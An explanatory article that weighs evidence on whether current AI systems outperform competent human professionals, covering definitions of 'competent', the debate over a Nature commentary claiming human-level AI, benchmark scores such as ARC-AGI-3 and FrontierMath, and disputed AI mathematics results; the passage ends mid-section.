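# Do current AI systems already outperform competent humans on cognitive tasks? The evidence and how to weigh it

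## What the claim says and the different ways it can be true

Large language models are computer programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and operate a computer. For several years researchers have compared these models with people on exams, pieces of professional work and projects that take days. Some conclude that the best AI systems already outperform competent humans on cognitive tasks, while others say the comparisons leave out much of what competent people do in their jobs.

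One table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page of a model available in November 2026, contains evidence for both sides. With tools, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by specialists in many academic fields to be hard even for experts. On the Remote Labor Index, where human judges compare an AI system's finished freelance projects with the work of paid professionals, it matched or beat the professional on 41.3% of projects. Each figure is the highest in its row. A model can therefore lead on a very hard exam and still do worse than professionals on almost six in ten freelance projects. Anthropic published these figures about its own product, and the table leaves out OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places both models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the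 research organisation Epoch AI computes from many tests.

Both tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The Remote Labor Index's scoring compares a system's work with a professional's. The exam score involves no such comparison, so 74.2% does not by itself show that the model outperformed anyone. To show that, a benchmark needs a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people reached on the same tasks under stated conditions. Published charts usually take this number from other sources. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for instance, uses reference scores from each benchmark's original authors, and for some tests, such as the science questions of GPQA, these are experts' scores.

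The claim doesn't specify which AI system, which human, what counts as better, or how much work counts as a task. People who fill in these details differently can look at the same results and disagree about whether the claim is true.

### Which AI system

The word "current" ties the claim to a particular month, but it can still refer either to the AI that any subscriber can use or to the best that exists. For example, Fable 5.2 automatically passes many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models as a safeguard. For some tests in those fields, Anthropic instead reports the scores of a related model, Mythos 5.2. Security teams must apply to use that model's advanced cybersecurity abilities.

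A bare model takes in a prompt and returns an output. To do a day's work, it needs a scaffold (some researchers call it a harness), which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an elaborate scaffold used by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that runs the Remote Labor Index with the company Scale AI. The Center ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, two scaffolds that programmers use daily, and added a tool for seeing the screen, clicking and typing. Each model worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer had no more objections or the project reached its spending cap of $50 ($150 for the more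 expensive Fable 5).

Elicitation is the work that goes into prompts, tools and budget to get a system's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look worse than it is, while strong elicitation can mislead readers who assume that an ordinary user would get the same result. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) estimated that pictures from the image generator DALL-E 2 reached an expert level, but that the system might be only competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that brought out its best work.

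A comparison with people can test either the model alone or the whole system, including its tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues for testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together, the parts may not be separable, and a score for the model alone would not predict how the product behaves. The paper acknowledges a drawback, which is that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness (the software and tools around it), as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A history quiz, for example, tests search rather than memory if the system can look up the answers online. The whole system seems the right choice for judging who does better work, since professionals also have computers and search engines, but the result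 should then be reported with the tools and budget used.

### Which human

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the scale that most directly defines "competent". They built it to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The scale has six rows, five of them for AI. The examples are narrow systems, which handle one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and they appear in the rows where the paper placed them.

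| Level | Standard of performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | smart speakers such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | the grammar checker Grammarly |
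| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The answer depends on who counts as a "skilled adult". Morris and colleagues count people who have the relevant skill, so for English writing they compare a system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This standard is lower than it first appears, because the median fluent adult is not a journalist or a copywriter. A system could be "competent" at writing in this sense and still not write well enough for any newspaper to publish its work. In the readings below, a competent human is someone at about the median of those who have trained for the task and practise it, which is a stricter standard for most paid work.

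Other proposals set an even lower bar or a different one. Burnell and colleagues would compare AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult" as its standard. Both standards suit the study of general mental abilities but are of little help in judging performance at particular jobs. The median adult in such a group has never drafted a contract or read an X-ray, so a system can beat that person at either task and still be useless to a law firm or a hospital.

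An AI system can be compared with the average person, the median professional, the top expert or a team, and it may outperform the average person long before it outperforms the median professional. In his 2024 One Useful Thing essay *Superhuman?*, Ethan Mollick described a stage at which people would rather consult an AI than a random expert, though the best humans would still outperform it. The team is the hardest to outperform and is most easily left out of studies, since much professional work reaches the client only after a colleague has checked it. A professional working under time pressure without colleagues to consult is easier to outperform than the same person in an office.

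Tools matter on the human side too. Burnell and colleagues think that people in a baseline study should have at least the same tools as the AI systems. Morris and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For example, they say that to learn whether a self-driving car is safe enough, one should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because it would replace that driver. By the same reasoning, once most accountants use AI, an AI system should be compared with an accountant who uses it.

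### What counts as better

Evaluators usually measure quality, either by having judges compare two pieces of work or by scoring work against a marking scheme. But a client also cares about speed, cost and the risk of a serious mistake, and a system can do better than a person on some of these and worse on others.

Burnell and colleagues treat speed as a separate measurement, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They point out that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both fixes are correct.

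Cost is harder to pin down, since the price of running the model is only part of it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, object on this ground to the often repeated claim that AI does professional tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper. The claim leaves out the human time that goes into specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into other work. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a professional charges $200 for a project, that an AI attempt costs $50, that checking it costs another $50, and that the client hires the professional whenever the attempt fails. If p is the chance of failure, the expected cost of trying the AI first is

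50 + 50 + 200p dollars.

That is less than $200 only if p is below one half. At a failure rate of 60%, the client pays $220 on average, so hiring the professional from the start would be cheaper, even though the AI's charge is only a quarter of the professional's. The example also assumes that the check catches every failure.

The last measure is serious errors. Two bookkeepers may produce work of the same average quality, even though one makes small mistakes throughout and the other makes only one mistake, leaving a bank loan out of a set of accounts. If a score is based on how often judges prefer each piece of work, every comparison counts equally, so these two can get the same score even though an employer would not consider them equals.

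### How much work counts as a task

Morris and colleagues use "cognitive" to mean non-physical, as most definitions in this field do. Their general category includes what they call metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. These tasks come up constantly in a job but rarely in an exam, where the questions are complete and there is nobody to ask.

A claim about cognitive tasks can be about a single task, most of the tasks in a job, or the whole job. Mollick's essay ranks its stages of AI in a similar way. At one stage, a system beats an average expert at a clearly defined and demanding task. At the next, it beats that expert at every task in some jobs. At the last, it does any task better than a human. The Levels of AGI scale only separates narrow from general, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for this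 and proposed five levels of generality instead. The criticism seems fair here, because much of the dispute about AI and professionals concerns the range between one task and nearly all of them.

Success on one task is weaker evidence that an AI system can do a whole job than it would be for a person, because people's abilities often come together. Someone who passes a bar exam can probably also follow a client's story, notice that a document is missing and remember in March what the client said in January. AI systems exceed experts on some tasks and fail on others that people find easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such capabilities "jagged" and notes that they are difficult to assess with a single metric. Performance can also differ between tasks that look alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that answers one prompt correctly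 and then gives a confident wrong answer to a similar one, and adds that a small change of wording or format can flip the result. The time a task takes a person does not reliably predict whether an AI system can do it. The Center for AI Safety mentions that current systems could not transcribe music, which is quick work for a skilled professional, but finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

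If a job consists of ten tasks that all have to be done, a system that beats the median professional at nine of them still cannot hold the job alone. This argument has limits, because human professionals also have weak spots, which their employers work around. Morris and colleagues do not expect a general system to perform at its level on every task, since individual people are not consistent across all tasks either. They require "most" cognitive tasks and think the right share will turn out to be very high, but they decline to name it. Burnell and colleagues would instead compare a system with a human sample on ten mental faculties, including attention, learning, memory and social cognition. They argue that a system below the human median on even one of these would probably struggle in some real situations, but they concede that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to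 practical work.

### Five readings of the claim

These choices can be combined into many possible claims. The five below run roughly from weak to strong. In each, the AI is the best generally available system, with its tools and a generous budget, and it works without human help once it has the brief. The human is a median practising professional with their usual tools. From Reading 3 onward, "as well as" covers quality, serious errors and total cost.

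| Reading | What it claims | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI beats the median professional on many short, well-specified tasks. | Exams and benchmarks with baselines from practising professionals |
| 2 | AI matches or beats the median professional on most of the separate tasks in many desk jobs. | Blind comparisons of finished work, on tasks that fairly represent each occupation |
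| 3 | AI carries most whole projects in those jobs from brief to delivery as well as the median professional. | Trials on complete projects, and on long tasks at high reliability |
| 4 | AI could do the entire job of the median professional in some occupations. | Months of work in a real post, with a record of errors, costs and human rescues |
| 5 | AI could replace the median professional in most desk jobs. | The same record across a representative range of occupations, and changes in hiring and output |

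Margondai and colleagues' main distinction is between bounded, well-specified tasks whose results can be evaluated and long work that has to be reliable. Reading 1 concerns the first kind of work, and Readings 3 to 5 concern the second. Reading 2 falls between them because a finished report or spreadsheet is real professional output, but somebody has already decided what the report should be about and gathered the files.

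A higher reading can be true even when lower ones are false. Reading 4 could be true of one occupation with repetitive work, perhaps customer support, while Readings 2 and 3 were false of desk jobs in general. Because the systems are so uneven, evidence for a low reading is also only weak evidence for a high one. The two figures for Fable 5.2 are compatible because a strong exam score is evidence about Reading 1, while the freelance projects are evidence about Reading 3.

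Morris and colleagues observe that showing a system lacks a given level of generality requires only finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot, whereas showing that it has that level requires a broad and growing set of tests. Readings 4 and 5 are also hard to judge from how AI is used, because both concern what it "could" do. Morris and colleagues deliberately define their levels by capability rather than deployment, since legal, ethical and social obstacles may keep a capable system out of use. The fact that a firm still employs accountants is therefore only weak evidence that AI cannot do accounting, though it is stronger evidence if the firm tried to replace them and went back.

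The argument that general intelligence has already arrived is a separate claim. It may require great breadth but no particular level of performance relative to professionals, so a person can accept it and reject Reading 3.

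## The argument that human-level AI is already here, and the replies

In February 2026 *Nature* published an invited commentary whose four authors, two of them philosophers, answered yes to the question in its title. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They do not propose a new test. Instead they ask what evidence people normally accept, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

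1. People credit one another with general intelligence because of how they behave, talk and solve problems. Nobody looks inside another person's head first.
2. A fair comparison holds machines to the same standard.
3. The best language models already do more than anyone would demand of a person.
4. Therefore these models have general intelligence.

The first premise relies on what philosophers call "inference to the best explanation". If a stranger follows a conversation and then solves a hard problem, intelligence explains this better than luck does.

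The evidence for the third premise comes in three levels, which Erika Johnson describes in the University of California's account of the commentary. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. It is named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should try to pass as human in a text conversation. In a test reported in March 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models meet the first two levels, and they don't think general intelligence requires the third.

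They also argue that a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, work the way a human mind does, or surpass human abilities, though critics often demand these things. No person is perfect or skilled at everything either, so Chen states the conclusion conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

However, an individual human is a modest standard for paid work, since many people with general intelligence would make poor bookkeepers or translators. Johnson also reports that Chen and colleagues treat speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of intelligence rather than part of it, and that they object to demands for perfect reliability. That is sensible in a definition of intelligence, but a system could meet this definition and still lack much of what matters to a client.

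### How the argument answers objections

One objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and must fail on anything truly new. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) summarises the commentary's reply that models have solved new, unpublished mathematical problems. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that the models predict the next piece of text, but considers this misleading as a full account of what systems built on them can do. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thinks that models only interpolate, or fill in the gaps between examples they have seen, but adds that most human work, even in science, is interpolation too. If so, the objection could be correct and still make little difference to most jobs.

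Another objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year. This is convincing as a point about performance, because a client has no reason to care how long the training took. It works less well for skills learned on the job. A new employee learns the firm's odd filing system from two or three examples, and learning it quickly is part of doing the work well.

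Their answer about false statements, or "hallucinations", also supports the claim about intelligence better than the claim about performance. They argue that people misremember things and assert them confidently too, so error alone cannot disqualify a machine. But a reader commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a commentary on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, pointed out that a professor can say roughly where her own answers are likely to be weak, whereas he considered a language model's errors completely unpredictable. He offered no data. If he is even partly right, a model with the same error rate as a person is less useful, because someone has to check everything it produces.

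One objection is that models have no body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien who communicated only by radio intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, another reader, found this puzzling because the commentary defines general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, then treats it as a human-centred bias to count tasks that involve moving about. His objection has little force for desk work, but it does show how much the verdict depends on which tasks are counted.

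### Replies about intelligence and replies about performance

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, rejects the definition itself, arguing that good output doesn't prove that intelligence produced it. An enormous look-up table containing a good answer to anything a person might type would pass every test that uses a keyboard, yet no one would call it intelligent. The argument is conceptual, so it doesn't matter that such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Anyone who agrees will think that the informal definition begs the question, because it assumes that performance is the mark of intelligence.

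This leaves the claim about performance untouched. A law firm that somehow owned the table would get excellent contracts out of it.

Maudlin's second point is more relevant to performance, although he doesn't use it that way. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should consider everything known about how the behaviour came about. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they would look more closely if they knew that many people had spent years making convincing fakes. Similarly, an employer who reads a candidate's exam results knows a good deal about how people get such results and what else they can usually do. The employer lacks that background knowledge about a machine, so the same results are a poorer guide to how it will do on untested tasks.

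Several papers distinguish benchmark scores from intelligence on other grounds. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data without creating any general ability to reason. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising scores are no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible. But if training has made a model better than most accountants at reconciling accounts, it outperforms them at that task even if it lacks a general ability to reason. The distinction between skill and general ability matters for performance mainly when the work is unlike anything in the training data.

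Chen and colleagues concede that present models do not form independent goals and typically act only when a user starts a task. They compare such models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, who describes himself as a novice on the subject, replied on Daily Nous that general intelligence may require the ability to form new goals in an unfamiliar situation and pursue them adaptively. Many jobs require this ability, whether or not general intelligence does. A good accountant, for example, phones a client before a tax deadline passes without waiting to be asked about it.

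*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* deals with performance more than the other replies do. In it, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, expand on a short response they published in *Nature*. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term. They also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Pigeons, for example, have learned to pick out photographs that contain people, even in new pictures, without showing that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

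Their comparison of human and machine judgment is more relevant to clients. In a study they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same final classification. When the evidence was limited or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a confident answer anyway. Scoring only the final answers would miss this difference, which could matter a great deal to an editor deciding whether to print a story.

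Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is weaker. They claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical occupation, but the studies they cite are from 2023 and predate every model now in wide use. They also cite a forecast that automation by AI will raise productivity across the economy by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which depends on how firms use AI as well as on what AI can do. Finally, they say that current systems struggle with long tasks and rely on people to define and check the work. This claim bears most directly on Reading 3 (whole projects from brief to delivery), and trials on complete projects can test it without settling what intelligence is.

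*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the commentary, objects more to the question than to the answer. Its first objection is only to terminology. It says that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use interchangeably with superintelligence and that brings to mind science-fiction androids. Its second objection affects how performance should be compared. The post argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another, which implies that AI and humans have to be compared one ability at a time. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reaches a similar view and expects AI's abilities to be uneven even within a single domain.

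### Scoring ten abilities separately

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, puts this into practice with a checklist of ten abilities. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built by analysing more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten percentage points, and a system that earns all 100 counts as AGI. Evaluators grade a system on many small tasks within each ability rather than on one fixed set of questions.

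On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth ten points: four for induction (working out a rule from examples), two each for deduction and for understanding what other people know or believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 earned seven, losing two points for induction and one for adaptation. The paper illustrates adaptation with a card game in which the player must infer the sorting rule from simple feedback.

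| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

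Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tests use ordinary tasks, such as recalling the name of someone the user introduced yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard mentioned earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia, because the system has to relearn the context in every interaction. They warn that even a system with a total score of 90% would be badly impaired if it scored zero on memory storage, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

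Developers partly make up for the gap by letting a model read very long documents at once or search stored files. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that long inputs are costly and do not scale to work that requires weeks of accumulated context. This standard seems too strict for judging performance, since a client cares whether the whole system remembers the instruction three weeks later.

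The two approaches also treat the memory score differently. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compared the models' failures to human neurological conditions that cause memory loss, and said that people with such deficits can still be generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues could accept this and keep their conclusion, but the models would still not qualify for the label under the checklist. There is less room for disagreement about performance, because someone who forgot each day's work overnight would struggle to manage a client's affairs for a year, however intelligent they were.

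There are other reasons to treat the 57% with care. A score of 100% represents a person who has mastered every ability on the list, so a typical graduate would presumably score lower. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the abilities equally, which makes hearing count as much as mathematics. They also say that they measure cognitive abilities rather than specialised professional know-how, and that the score does not directly predict automation. In August 2026 the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model from 2025.

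### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, updated in October 2025, requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

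Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives Astra 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning. On its launch page, OpenAI quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt, who said that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark", a claim limited to that test. The Australian magazine Information Age reported that the foundation saw meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra was AGI. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop, who wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers one specific part of intelligence, and that there will probably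 never be a single test for all of it.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Yet in his first reaction, quoted by gleem in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called Astra impressive and cited reports that it was a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, something he had urged for years. ARC Prize likewise describes how Astra turned the mechanics of unfamiliar games into logical rules. This is evidence against the view that language models cannot cope with novelty, at least in games of this kind.

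Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI* but then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable about the bet, but returning to the earlier definition would not prove Huang right. Astra would then need full marks on all ten abilities, including storing long-term memories, and a high score on unfamiliar games cannot show that.

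## Exams, competitions, puzzles and unsolved problems

Much of the evidence that AI systems outperform people comes from tests like ARC-AGI-3, where each problem is self-contained and a marker can tell whether a solution is right. The best systems now do very well on most of these tests, including some that the test designers expected to stay difficult for years.

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein and colleagues, who published GPQA in 2023, wanted questions that an outsider could not answer by searching. Skilled people from other fields got only about a third right, even with full web access. OpenAI later gave the Diamond questions to people with PhDs in the relevant subjects, who scored about 70%. Its o1 model passed that score in September 2024.

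*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers many more subjects. Its final public set has 2,500 questions. One requires translating an ancient Palmyrene inscription, and another is about the tendons that a small bone supports in a hummingbird's tail. Most questions need a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice. The organisers kept a question only if leading models had failed it, so models' very low initial scores partly reflect this selection. There is no human baseline, and no single person could know the answers in so many fields.

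Scale AI also publishes a calibration score for the exam, next to accuracy. When a well-calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to its answers, about 90% of them are right. Most of the early models had a calibration error above 70%, because they assigned high confidence to answers that were nearly all wrong.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Professional mathematicians wrote its problems, which could take a specialist weeks to solve. Each has a definite answer, such as a large whole number, that a program can check and nobody could plausibly guess. Tier 4 has no human baseline.

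Solving ARC-AGI-2 tasks requires almost no knowledge. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about five minutes per task on average, and the foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained participants to make sure people could solve them all.

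Competitions have their own human scores. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, secondary-school students write full proofs for six problems over two days, and each proof earns up to seven points. At the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for universities, teams of three students share one computer for five hours and try to solve 12 problems. A solution counts only if the program passes every hidden test.

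| Test | What people score | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | about 70% (PhD holders in the subject) | about 39%, GPT-4 (November 2023) | 91.9%, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | no baseline | below 10% (January 2025) | 74.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 with tools (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | no baseline | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, corrected set (September 2026) |
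| ARC-AGI-2 | people can solve every task | single digits (March 2025) | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | people can solve every game | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 35 of 42 points for a gold medal in 2025 | 28 points, Google DeepMind (July 2024) | 35 points, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (July 2025) |
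| ICPC world finals | 11 of 12 problems (best team in 2025) | none | 12 of 12, OpenAI (September 2025) |

Newer tests have also stayed hard for AI for less time. ARC-AGI-1, the first of the grid puzzles, appeared in 2019 and stayed hard until 2024. FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed hard for 14 months, and ARC-AGI-3 for about six.

The competitions give the clearest comparison in the table because the people worked on the same problems as the AI systems, under published rules. But the people were students, and professionals seldom meet such problems at work. At the ICPC, GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last, so the result is evidence about the best system OpenAI could assemble that month, which most customers could not use.

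### ARC-AGI-3 step by step

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules introduced in the early ones.

The foundation counts how many actions a system needs to finish each level and compares that with a human baseline, roughly the number that the median successful player needed. If h is the human number and a is the system's, then

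level score = (h / a)²

A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1% for that level, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. A cap stops a system from earning much more than full credit for completing a level unusually efficiently. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the game's score and the fifth is worth one third. The final result is the average over all games.

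A system that matches the human baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck earns (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or about 67%. A system that finishes all five levels but needs twice as many actions as people do earns only 25%. A score of 62.7% therefore does not mean that a system solved 62.7% of the games.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person might not complete them all.

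GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores because the foundation ran it in two harnesses. The standard harness has the same interface for every company's model. Between turns, it keeps only the reasoning that a model writes in its visible notes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between turns and compress long conversations so that the model can continue.

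ARC Prize found that the choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. In the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies or measuring how much a new model improves on an old one. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the adapter. OpenAI had already complained that the standard harness limited Sol's performance. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described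 a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

The Provider Adapter is more relevant to whether an AI system outperforms people, since human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. With this adapter, Astra did better than people. At the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the best adapter run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed.

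A harness should give a model only limited help. In early trials, the foundation asked researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had in effect solved part of the problem for the model. Keeping a model's own reasoning is different, because it adds no information about the games.

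### Problems that nobody had solved

Testing a model on an unsolved problem doesn't require a human baseline, because if every expert who tried had failed, a correct solution is better than anything they produced. The model also can't have memorised the answer, because nobody had found one.

It is hard to know whether a problem really was unsolved and whether the solution is correct. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that the model had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant he did not know of a solution.

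A year later Bloom helped build a more careful test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures chosen from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a leading journal. The AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It has no internet access and gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%).

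In the same month, this model had solved all but one of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. The gap shows how much easier it is to find an answer that somebody already knows. Mathematicians had solved none of the 68 problems, so Astra's 3% doesn't mean it is worse than they are. A test made of unsolved problems can only show that a system exceeds experts.

In its next and much larger release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. The model solved several of the Erdős conjectures. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI.

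Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces the withdrawals to a single sign error, which broke the argument in one paper and affected two others, and adds that the company revised 14 more. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the majority that had no Lean proof.

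Checking the rest is slow because many of the papers are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. The release also included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. At the end of November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reported that nobody had verified that proof. A number theorist whose own work the proof simplified doubted that anyone understood it.

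Lean removes the need to trust the model's reasoning, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained when OpenAI announced ten earlier results. Three prize problems show how much this can vary.

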